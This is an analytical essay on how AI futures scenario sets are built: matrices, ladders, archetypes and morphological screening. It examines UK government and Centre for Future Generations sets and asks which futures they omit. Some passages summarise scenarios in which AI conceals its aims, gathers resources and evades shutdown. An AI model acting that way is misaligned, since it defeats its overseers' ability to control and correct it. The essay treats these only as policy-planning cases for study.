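These six factors give 64 combinations. The ministry judges speed and concentration to be the most important and uncertain, so it makes them its axes. Each quadrant fixes those two factors and leaves the other four open, which allows 16 combinations. The ministry writes one story per quadrant, so it describes 4 of the 64 combinations, or about 6%.

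In a rough version of the earlier definitions, gradual disempowerment requires two particular levels: AI replaces most workers, and people lose influence step by step. A lasting stalemate requires three: several powers are roughly equal, rivals can stop a bid for dominance, and relations stay the same for ten years.

| Quadrant | Combinations | With gradual disempowerment | With lasting stalemate | With both |
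|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one power ahead | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, several level | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Slow, one power ahead | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, several level | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 64 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Gradual disempowerment occurs in a quarter of all combinations, but a set of four stories can still miss it. If the writers tossed a coin for each open factor, gradual disempowerment would have a 68% chance of appearing in at least one of the four stories, and a lasting stalemate would have a 44% chance.

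Writers want the four stories to contrast, so they look for what makes each quadrant distinctive rather than choosing at random. Fast progress with one power ahead suggests a story about dominance, while fast progress with several powers evenly matched suggests a race. Gradual disempowerment fits all four quadrants equally well, so a team looking for contrast has a reason to leave it out of every story or mention it only briefly in all of them.

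A lasting stalemate gets left out for another reason. The concentration axis shows whether several powers are evenly matched, but not whether anything keeps them that way, so a race that one side will win next year and a balance that will hold for decades occupy the same point on the grid. Scenario writers are likely to choose the race because it makes a more eventful story.

The counts are only illustrative, because real factors are not independent. AI probably has to improve a lot before it can replace most workers, so gradual disempowerment should be more common in the fast quadrants. Some of the 64 combinations may also be impossible.

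A set that covers a low percentage of the combinations can still be adequate. One story per quadrant is enough if a policy would fare about equally well in all 16 combinations within each quadrant. It would not be enough for a finance ministry that relies on income tax, because its revenue depends on whether AI replaces workers or assists them.

### Ladders with one axis

Some scenario sets have only a single axis. Their scenarios form a ladder on which each rung has more of the same thing.

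Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ordered by AI capability. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but it needs a lot of help and remains unreliable. If progress slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people in cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

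This one scale is based on nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each is scored from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁹, or nearly two million, profiles. Many would be absurd, and abilities tend to improve together, so four scenarios are a defensible summary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe two variants of each scenario. In some variants, such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, one kind of ability lags behind the rest, which restores some of the unevenness that the scale removes.

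All twelve descriptions cover what AI can do, but none specifies who controls it, whether its owners still need workers, or whether rival states can hold one another back. Gradual disempowerment could happen at any of the higher capability levels, and a stalemate could happen at any level. The omission is reasonable for the OECD's stated purpose, which is to provide a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts. It becomes a problem if a government treats the baseline as a full set of futures and prepares only for different levels of AI capability. The OECD reports that the work has already contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

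A set of scenarios ordered by AI capability can also become outdated quickly. The evidence for this set ends in October 2025, and its lowest scenario has capabilities levelling off at roughly what AI could do then, which newer systems have since surpassed.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, orders its scenarios by how much AI changes the economy. Its model divides the US economy into tasks that people or machines can perform. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

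This is more informative than a forecast with a high and a low case, because the model shows what would have to be true of AI for each outcome to occur. A scenario consists of seven inputs. Five describe AI:

- how many tasks it affects
- how widely firms use it for them
- how much it improves each task
- how often it replaces people instead of assisting them
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one it takes over

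The other two are labour market obstacles that slow the movement of workers to new jobs. Three levels for each input would give 2,187 combinations, and the paper names three of them.

On this ladder, more growth comes with more disruption. No scenario describes AI that displaces many workers but adds little to output, although the inputs would allow it. Anthropic partly makes up for this with an online tool, *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, in which readers enter their own expectations and see what economy the model produces. Readers can use it to explore scenarios outside the ladder, but they can't vary anything the model doesn't contain.

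The extreme scenario includes much of the economic side of gradual disempowerment. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since the economy is about a third larger, workers together earn roughly what they would have earned without AI, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out, while the gains go to investors. The model does not cover workers' political influence. Korinek and colleagues say that they leave out political economy and catastrophic risks, and Axios adds that the scenarios do not include opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI. These stated exclusions are specific enough for a reader to act on, so they are not blind spots for anyone who sees them.

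Readers who see only the results might conclude that the problem is only one of distribution. Anthropic writes on its public page that society is far wealthier in the high-growth scenarios, "so the challenge is making sure that the gains are broadly shared". But sharing the gains would not by itself restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

Ladders also draw attention to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and found that the median answers about AI implied an economy close to the "substantial" scenario, the middle of their three. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but readers who learn that the public's expectations match the middle one may well treat it as the forecast.

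### Recurring story types

Axes start from uncertain factors, while archetypes are story types that recur in accounts of the future. Planners can write new scenarios by asking what their topic would look like in each archetype, or use archetypes to sort other people's scenarios.

The futurist Jim Dator collected images of the future for decades at the University of Hawaii and concluded that they fell into four types, which he described in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009). In continued growth, the economy keeps expanding much as before. In collapse, society breaks down. In discipline, people organise life around limits or shared values, often to protect something that growth threatens. In transformation, technology or a change of outlook produces a society unlike any before it. Dator did not treat continued growth as the most likely future, although governments usually plan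 for it.

In *Branch Points* (1997), the Global Scenario Group, an international sustainability team, proposed three families of scenarios, each with two variants. Conventional Worlds continues present trends, either through markets or with strong policy reform. Barbarization leads to either general breakdown or a Fortress World, where elites protect themselves in enclaves and keep everyone else out. Great Transitions leads to either small self-sufficient communities or a new form of sustainable global society.

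Fergnani and Song's *The six scenario archetypes framework* (2020) derives six types of scenario from 140 science fiction films set in the future: Growth & Decay, Threats & New Hopes, Wasteworlds, The Powers that Be, Disarray and Inversion. In Inversion, humans are no longer dominant, which is the nearest any of these frameworks comes to gradual disempowerment. But filmmakers need conflict, so they are more likely to show machines conquering humanity than institutions slowly ceasing to need people.

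The case for archetypes rests partly on reviews that found that many scenarios converge on a few types. In *Scenario Archetypes* (2012), Hunt and colleagues identified more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted a little over 160 of them into the Global Scenario Group's six variants. They judged four of the variants distinct enough for most work with the public: Market Forces, Policy Reform, Fortress World and New Sustainability Paradigm.

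That is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears. Hunt and colleagues used an existing structure, so their result shows that a reader can fit many scenarios into six categories, but not how much of each scenario had to be left out to make it fit. The Global Scenario Group's work was also well known by then, and later writers may have produced similar stories because they had read it.

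### How sorting hides a new future

A scenario of gradual disempowerment could fit several of Dator's four types. If the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve in the scenario, continued growth is the obvious choice. A reviewer who focused on the technology might choose transformation, and one who noticed the automated police might choose discipline. Because the four types are broad enough to cover almost any scenario, reviewers will rarely find one that doesn't fit and so shows that a type is missing.

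The harm comes when a team that wants one scenario per type keeps only the most typical example of continued growth and drops the story of gradual disempowerment as a duplicate. That story was worth having because institutions in it no longer need people, but the scenarios weren't sorted by that feature.

Sorting scenarios into story types takes a lot of judgement, as *Unlocking Possibilities* by the consulting firm EY shows. It describes four AI futures for 2030: steady evolution, transformative change, cautious recalibration and a concentration of market power. The first three resemble growth, transformation and discipline. The fourth doesn't clearly fit any type, and a reviewer would probably classify it as growth too, along with a future in which power was widely spread.

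A lasting stalemate is slightly better covered, because reviews of environmental scenarios often include a type in which the world splits into competing regions, and a stalemate would fit there. But this type specifies only that rivals exist, which is the first of the four conditions for a stalemate, so it would also fit a trade war, an arms race that one bloc is about to win, or simple isolation.

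Archetypes have an advantage over axes for writing scenarios. A team that follows Dator must write a collapse, even if its managers don't want one. Neither of the two ladders has a collapse among its main scenarios, and neither does Gahntz's matrix, because no level of capital or commoditisation amounts to a collapse. Archetypes therefore protect against leaving out familiar disasters, but not unfamiliar futures, because a story becomes an archetype only after people have told it many times.

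### Why planners keep using them

Planners have good reasons to accept these losses. The matrix works with people who have never built scenarios, and Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed, flexibility and diversity of participants among its hallmarks. *Scenario Building* also notes that planners often use the matrix to check that a policy is robust in a range of environments. PA Consulting, which sells its own version, argues that four stories simplify uncertainty enough to make it easy to talk about. A minister might remember what Brent Crude AI means a year later, but not what combination 37 of 64 means.

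Shared axes also make futures comparable. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and use different methods. Korinek and colleagues' ladder puts them on one scale, with cautious academic estimates near the bottom, the 2023 forecasts of banks and consultancies in the middle, and accounts of explosive growth at the top. Archetypes similarly let reviewers compare stories that share no numbers.

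These advantages matter most when a team knows which factors its decision depends on. Gahntz wants to know which competition policies suit which kind of market, and takes the axes directly from that question. The advantages matter less for a general-purpose set, because its makers cannot know what decisions its users will face.

The two-axis method is also weaker when an important factor does not look uncertain. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide for practitioners, praises the method's rich narratives but warns that it tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present". Teams pick axes from the things they already argue about. If a workshop ranked its factors by uncertainty, institutions' dependence on human labour would probably be near the bottom, if it was listed at all.

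### More factors and different axes

The easiest repair is to draw another matrix. Six factors allow 15 pairs of axes. If the foreign ministry crossed leverage with blocking, gradual loss of influence would define half of the square, and the power of rivals to stop one another would define the other axis. Both test futures would be much harder to leave out. But speed of progress would become a detail within the quadrants, and the ministry would still have only four stories. Keeping both matrices would give it at most eight of the 64 combinations, and eight is more than Wack thought managers could absorb.

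A team can also hold an important development constant. Peter Frase's book *Four Futures* (2016), which PA Consulting uses to illustrate the method, assumes far-reaching automation in every quadrant and varies scarcity and inequality. Where both are high, a powerful few keep the scarce resources and no longer need anyone else's labour. An author who starts from lost leverage can therefore take it seriously in a matrix.

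Roth and colleagues go further and propose treating each end of an axis as a separate yes-or-no factor. They argue that many axes are false distinctions, whose two ends are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example is a matrix on digital transformation by Bodrožić and Adler. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from business process management to collaborative management. A government's policy can be both laissez-faire and proactive if it leaves most industries alone but actively builds up one of them, and a command economy is neither. Treating the four ends as separate factors gives 16 combinations. The original matrix shows 4, and Roth and colleagues object that it leaves out the other 12 without comment.

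How serious that is depends on whether the ends are compatible. If laissez-faire and proactive policy were opposites, the extra combinations would be contradictions and the matrix would lose nothing by leaving them out. Roth and colleagues accept this, and think a two-axis matrix is sufficient when its distinctions are sound. The ministry's concentration axis would fail their test, because "one power far ahead" and "several powers about level" leave out a world where different powers lead in different fields.

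Their most useful suggestion is the null scenario, in which none of the chosen factors plays a key role. Planners usually skip it because it seems to imply that the exercise was pointless. It would be valuable for the ministry's matrix. If a team asked what might decide the future if neither speed nor concentration did, it would have to consider how institutions treat people they no longer need, and gradual disempowerment is one answer.

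The design can take any number of factors, but each new one doubles the list of combinations. Each factor is also yes or no, so "slightly ahead" and "far ahead" count as the same unless the team adds another factor. Even with a complete list, the team still has to choose which combinations to write up. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

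Archetypes need a different remedy, since adding more of them only creates narrower categories. Reviewers could record the level of each factor in a scenario before they assign it to an archetype. If people kept their leverage in one continued-growth scenario and lost it in another, the records would show that difference and give the team a reason to keep both.

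## Sets built by combining many factors and discarding combinations

A team that finds two axes too few can use morphological analysis. The team lists several factors with a few levels each, treats every combination of levels as a possible future, and discards the combinations it judges inconsistent. Because the team lists all the combinations before choosing which to develop into stories, a future is harder to overlook than in a two-axis matrix. The UK government has built two sets of AI scenarios this way, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published another in 2025.

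### Checking pairs instead of combinations

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes later uses, from engineering design to creative writing. In Zwicky's procedure, the levels of each factor must cover every possibility without overlapping, and planners check the whole list of combinations for consistency before choosing any to use (Johansen, *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*).

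That check removes most combinations. Six factors with four levels each give 4,096 combinations, too many to judge one at a time. Planners judge pairs of levels instead, and if two levels can't occur together, they strike out every combination that contains both. N factors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so six factors form 15. Each pair of factors has 16 pairs of levels, which makes 240 judgements in total. Nine such factors would give 262,144 combinations but need only 576 judgements.

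Checking pairs of levels instead of whole combinations saves no work when there are very few factors. The first UK set had five factors with two levels each, which makes 40 pairs but only 32 combinations.

Analysts strike out pairs for several kinds of reason, and Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives examples from real projects. A Swedish plan for bomb shelters could not combine building only in the largest cities with giving everyone the same quality of shelter, because the two contradict each other. A Japanese study of disasters could not combine earthquakes with a strategy of preventing them, because nobody knows how to do that. Other exclusions are normative. Swedish fire services could have received specialised equipment without the training to use it, but their chiefs thought that would be bad policy. Ritchey (2022),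 in *General Morphological Analysis*, warns that planners must use normative exclusions with care and label them clearly, since readers may otherwise think the excluded combinations are impossible.

Ritchey also recommends adding a middle verdict for pairs that are possible but unlikely or awkward, and recording the reason for each verdict immediately, because clients will ask. Beginners tend to find too many incompatibilities. They notice that one factor affects another through a third and rule out pairs that could occur together, which removes futures that should have stayed in the set.

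### What one exclusion costs

Ruling out one pair of levels removes every combination that contains it, whatever the levels of the other factors. That is one combination in sixteen if both factors have four levels, and one in four if both are yes-or-no factors. Using factors with fewer levels shortens the list, but it also means that each screening mistake removes a larger share of the combinations.

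Work by Norwegian defence planners, which the Centre for Future Generations cites as a precedent, shows how many combinations one judgement can remove. In 2006 the planners described threats to Norway by actor, goal, method and means, with 4, 4, 8 and 6 levels respectively. That gave 768 combinations, of which 12 survived the check. The planners ruled out any state taking control of the whole country because they thought Russia, the only candidate, lacked the capacity, given how long it would need to build up its forces and how NATO could respond. Since overthrowing the government would require full control, they also dropped that goal, which removed 192 combinations, a quarter of the list. Johansen notes that changing the verdict on any pair would change the result, and recommends testing alternative verdicts.

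The planners grouped the 12 survivors into six classes meant to cover every relevant threat. They revised the set in 2014, 2018 and 2022. *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* (Johansen, 2022) starts from a shorter list of 324 combinations but keeps 32 and groups them into nine classes. The planners added classes such as influence operations and unconventional warfare because the line between war and peace had blurred. The first set was complete only for the factors and levels that the planners had thought of in 2006.

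### The first UK set

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), written in 2023, groups 27 uncertainties into five factors: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gives each factor two extreme outcomes, which it calls an "unrealistically binary simplification", and restores some of the detail in the stories.

The clustering tied some uncertainties together. At the high end of "use", AI was part of daily life, and government and business sought the public's views about it. At the low end, AI was less common, and government and business ignored the public. Neither extreme described a society that uses AI everywhere without consulting the public, which is probably where gradual disempowerment fits best. The method can produce such a future only if use and consultation are separate factors.

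After checking the extremes against one another, the team discarded 19 of the 32 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting, so eight combinations that had passed the check never became scenarios. The team's account of its method does not identify the 19, so a reader can't tell whether a missing combination failed the check or was dropped after the vote.

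The team also says it deliberately left out every future that was "largely benign or favourable", because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need government action, and the scenarios had to exclude new UK policies. It warns that it worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

### The 2026 update

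For the June 2026 set, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate factor so that it would no longer conflate how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. It also rewrote the five-point scale for each factor. Six factors with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, or 64 if only the two extremes of each factor are counted. The office says it used the same method as before, but it reports no new count of surviving combinations and no new vote. It describes reviewing the old factors, rewriting the old scenarios and adding one new scenario, which is closer to editing the previous set than to searching the combinations again.

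The table gives the scores for both sets. The 2026 scores come from the scenario texts, because other parts of the publication sometimes give different ones. Slow Burn, for example, scores 4 for security in the text but about 5 in the description of its chart, and its access score is 3 in the text but 2 in an annex.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Access | Security | Cooperation |
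|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | | |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | – | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | – | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | – | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **2026 set** | | | | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
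| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the team thought plausible for 2030. A score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026 for capability, and widespread use for adoption.

The update filled one gap but created two others. Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation, whereas no scenario in the 2023 set scored above 3. The team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both involve AI that escapes control, but Unpredictable Advanced AI also combined the most capable AI with the widest access and little use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score above 1 has an access score of at most 3 and an adoption score of at least 4, so the set no longer includes powerful AI that anyone can obtain or powerful AI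 that few people use.

The office discloses the second omission in the warning about high capability and low adoption. An annex addresses the first, explaining that faster progress would probably come from leading companies with vast data and computing power, which would then control access. That is a fair reason to think the combination less likely. But the same annex reports that open models currently match closed ones about three months after the closed models appear, so the combination is hard to call implausible.

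Elsewhere the team treats such links as tendencies, not prohibitions. According to the annex, insecure AI will probably get less autonomy and displace fewer workers. Yet Take-Off, the set's most dangerous future, has the lowest score for security and the highest for displacement, because in its story an arms race leads people to dismiss safety concerns and the AI conceals its aims. A strict rule against that pair of scores would have excluded this scenario.

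Making displacement a separate factor was also useful. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do, but unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. But large-scale displacement occurs only alongside concentrated AI development and the lowest cooperation score. If a policy fails in both high-displacement scenarios, a finance ministry can't easily tell whether lost jobs or profits flowing abroad caused the failure.

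The set has other stated limits. None of the scenarios includes a new UK policy response, because officials use the scenarios to test their own policies. The scenarios also share a background assumption that no regulation, major redistribution of income or public backlash has prevented the events described. This leaves out futures in which people successfully resist, as Jedlička expects some to do.

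The office also says that its factors do not explicitly focus on societal impacts, although the stories cover some of them under adoption and displacement. It suggests that policymakers further explore subjects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality. People's influence over institutions is not one of the factors. The writers can still describe its loss in any story, but the screening can't separate futures where people keep that influence from futures where they lose it.

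Users may narrow the set again. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would arrive, so it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its own stress tests. This left out both scenarios in which progress slows.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations used more factors for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set it developed between August 2024 and April 2025. The Centre began with 25 factors that could change major policy, investment or research decisions, kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question.

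| Factor | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably performs well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work |
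| Narrow US lead | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating rivalry | The US and China have both launched big state-backed projects to win a decisive advantage |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

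The published tables list 13 of the 16 rejected factors. Ten, including public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan, are "upstream", meaning they matter mainly because of their effect on other factors. Three (fast uptake, job loss and decisive strategic advantage) are "downstream", meaning they mostly follow from other factors.

Dropping a downstream factor does no harm if the remaining factors determine its value. Dropping fast uptake, defined as a billion weekly users, lost little because the outcome was hardly uncertain. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Dropping the factor for job loss matters more. The Centre argues that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which the factor for automated research partly captures. But the two UK scenarios with equal capability and very different unemployment suggest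 that institutions, costs and consumer demand also matter. Without a factor for job loss, the list of combinations can't distinguish a future in which capable AI replaces workers from one in which it assists them.

The Centre dropped decisive strategic advantage as a factor because it expected superintelligence to probably bring such an advantage. A lasting stalemate requires that this not happen, or at least that no single power reach superintelligence alone. So the Centre's longer list included the factors that would best have identified gradual disempowerment and a lasting stalemate, but the Centre removed both before forming any combinations.

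### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 (2⁹) combinations. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions with its reasons.

- The alignment rule removes futures with neither automated AI research nor solved alignment. Without automated research, the Centre argues, AI is less likely to become highly capable, so alignment matters less.
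- The rivalry rule removes futures with escalating US–China rivalry but no automated research. The Centre thinks AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that such research would bring.
- The front-runner rule removes futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement.
- The open-model rule removes futures with powerful open models and inadequate guardrails.

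Applying the rules as coded, one after another, gives these totals:

| Combinations left | With automated AI research | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| After the alignment rule | 256 | 128 | 384 |
| After the rivalry rule | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| After the front-runner rule | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| After the open-model rule | 168 | 42 | 210 |

The order affects the intermediate totals but not the result. About 41% of the combinations survive, almost the same share as in the first UK set, where 13 out of 32 did. Ritchey reports that usually only 1% to 10% survive with this method, though often more do in studies of the distant future, where it is hard to rule things out.

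The rules keep about two-thirds of the futures with automated research, but only a sixth of those without it. In all 42 of the slower futures that remain, alignment is solved and there is no escalating rivalry between the United States and China.

Testing alternative verdicts, as Johansen recommends, shows how much the number of slower futures depends on two judgements. Dropping either the alignment rule or the rivalry rule would double that number to 84, and dropping both would raise it to 168, the same as the number of faster futures.

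### Were these futures implausible?

The alignment rule excludes the conditions that held when the Centre wrote it in April 2025, when no known method could guarantee the alignment of AI far beyond human ability and AI had not yet tripled the speed of AI research. The rule would make sense only if those conditions could not last, but the Centre does not argue this. It says that alignment is less important in such futures, which is a judgement about relevance.

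The Centre may therefore have merged futures instead of deleting them. If alignment makes little difference when progress is slow, one version can represent both solved and unsolved alignment, and the coding keeps the solved one. The Centre says elsewhere that it folded variations into other scenarios when they did not fundamentally change the story, and that it lost some nuance this way. If it did so here, the 42 slower combinations represent more than 42 futures.

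Merging two versions of a scenario is harmless only if a policy would work about equally well in both. The UK's Open Frontier scenario suggests one policy might not. AI progress slows in that scenario too, but operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause outages. A regulator preparing for a slow future with solved alignment would have no reason to plan for such losses of control.

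The rivalry rule is harder to explain as a merger, since the Centre calls the combination unrealistic. Its argument depends on governments responding to gains once they arrive. But governments also spend based on what they expect a technology to do, so the first-mover belief that Frelinger and Mueller describe can start a race before anyone has built AGI. Open Frontier also comes close to this excluded combination, with slow progress, a world largely split into US and Chinese spheres, and conflict in East Asia. It is not an exact counterexample, because AI speeds up research in that scenario by an unspecified amount.

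The screening was also uneven. The rules leave 84 combinations in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably carry out a six-step office task. They also leave 48 in which Washington and Beijing are racing for dominance while both are bound by an agreement to restrict AI development. Both kinds seem stranger than a slow future in which nobody has solved alignment, though neither is impossible, and a treaty might well coexist with a race for a while. The later grouping may have removed these combinations, so the team may have taken forward fewer than the 210 left by the published rules.

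Two of the rules are worded differently from their coding. The Centre says it left out open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. Yet the code removes open models with failed guardrails, which are the misuse cases. The code is probably a mistake, since one of the finished scenarios, Decentralised Mayhem, is about AI-driven cyberattacks. If so, the set leaves out the future in which powerful open models turn out to be fairly safe. A government deciding whether to restrict these models would want to consider that future, but a careful reader can add it because the Centre discloses the omission.

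The front-runner rule is more confusing because the list of factors defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, while the explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year. Under the list's definition, the US lead could not be narrow if an American company were a year ahead of everyone, so the only possible futures the rule removes are those with a front-runner from another country. One example is a future with a Chinese company far ahead of all its rivals, if "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. Under the other definition, the rule removes futures with an American front-runner. The wording changes which futures are removed, but the total is 210 either way because each version of each rule removes the same number of combinations.

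Readers can find these problems only because the Centre published its rules. They cannot check the UK team's 19 discarded combinations in the same way, because the team did not identify them.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The Centre next grouped the 210 surviving combinations into about ten typical stories, an average of about 21 combinations each. It says it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers. The team discussed which clusters were "must-have" scenarios and whether changing a factor within a cluster would alter the decisions policymakers faced.

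Several stories began the same way, so the final set has five scenarios with two endings each. Plateau ends in A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem, and Big AI ends in The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail. Diplomacy ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause, and Take-off ends in The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control. Arms Race ends in Hot War or Multipolar World.

The last of these endings was not part of the original plan. The team had assumed that an escalating race between state-backed AI projects would lead to acute conflict. During the feedback rounds, experts suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a sustained standoff between several powers. The Centre gave each outcome its own ending because it considered the difference important for policy.

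This supports the criticism that a systematic method can miss an important future. None of the nine factors distinguishes a race that ends in war from one that continues without war, so both outcomes fit the same combination. Better screening rules would not have separated them. A factor for whether China moves against Taiwan might have helped, since an invasion of Taiwan triggers Hot War, but the team had set that factor aside as upstream.

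It is also evidence that the project's safeguard worked. The Centre expected its own judgements of plausibility to be limited, and recruited 20 experts from outside industry partly to point out futures it had missed. They found one, and the team changed the set. After DeepSeek released its models, the Centre also revised an ending of Take-off to spread AI development across more countries. But experts can add only the futures that one of them thinks of, and the Centre acknowledges that some perspectives may still have been underrepresented.

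## What drops out when experts choose and write the stories

The experts who reviewed the Centre for Future Generations' draft noticed that a future was missing. Experiments dating back to the 1970s suggest that reviewers should not count on noticing such gaps, because people who look at a list of possibilities tend to underestimate what it leaves out.

### What people miss in a shortened list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment about cars that won't start, which the same three psychologists first published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two other groups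 saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added the share of those causes to "all other problems".

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
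| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the branches that remained. When the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed, for example, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall.

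The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. However, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same shortened tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

The most worrying detail for publishers of scenario sets is that every group read in the instructions that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which is close to the usual disclaimer that a set is not exhaustive. Because every group read this warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't prevent the error.

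### Why the error happens

People may give "other" a small share because they trust the tree's designer. If a competent expert drew the tree, the main causes are probably on it, and a small share is a sensible guess. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying the cover story's credibility, and found that credibility accounted for none of the error. They attribute the error to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ambiguity adds to the error when people can't tell which category a cause belongs to.

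In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. In the same experiments, people who had to think of many additional causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few, apparently because they found the task hard and took that as a sign that little was missing. This mainly affected people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on what they recalled. A facilitator who asks a group of generalists for ten missing futures might therefore leave them more satisfied with the set than one who asks for two.

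*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes a different explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% on a tree with seven branches and 25% on a tree with four, so the layout of the tree affects the answer. This bias also shrinks as knowledge grows, though leading experts in decision analysis still show it. If readers treat scenarios the same way, a development that appears in two of five scenarios will seem about twice as likely as one that appears in only one. A future with no scenario would get no share, since few sets include an entry for "all other futures".

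Nobody in these experiments read a scenario set or made policy, and officials who use scenarios rarely divide 100 points among them. The experiments show how easily people overlook an omission, but not how much that would worsen policy.

### Dramatic futures come to mind first

Availability probably also affects which futures experts suggest. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to judge how often Americans died of various causes. The participants thought homicide and stroke killed about the same number of people, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. They generally overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated those that kill one person at a time without making the news.

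Experts are also slow to detect effects that build up over time, which Slovic and colleagues list among the ways experts overlook routes to disaster. For example, people had long known that coal-fired power led to mining accidents, but were slow to discover how acid rain from coal plants harmed ecosystems. Gradual disempowerment would build up over time too, as the damage from acid rain did. When experts vote for the most interesting futures, as the UK team's experts did in 2023, it may lose to a future with a cyberattack in it.

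### Whether scenarios widen people's thinking

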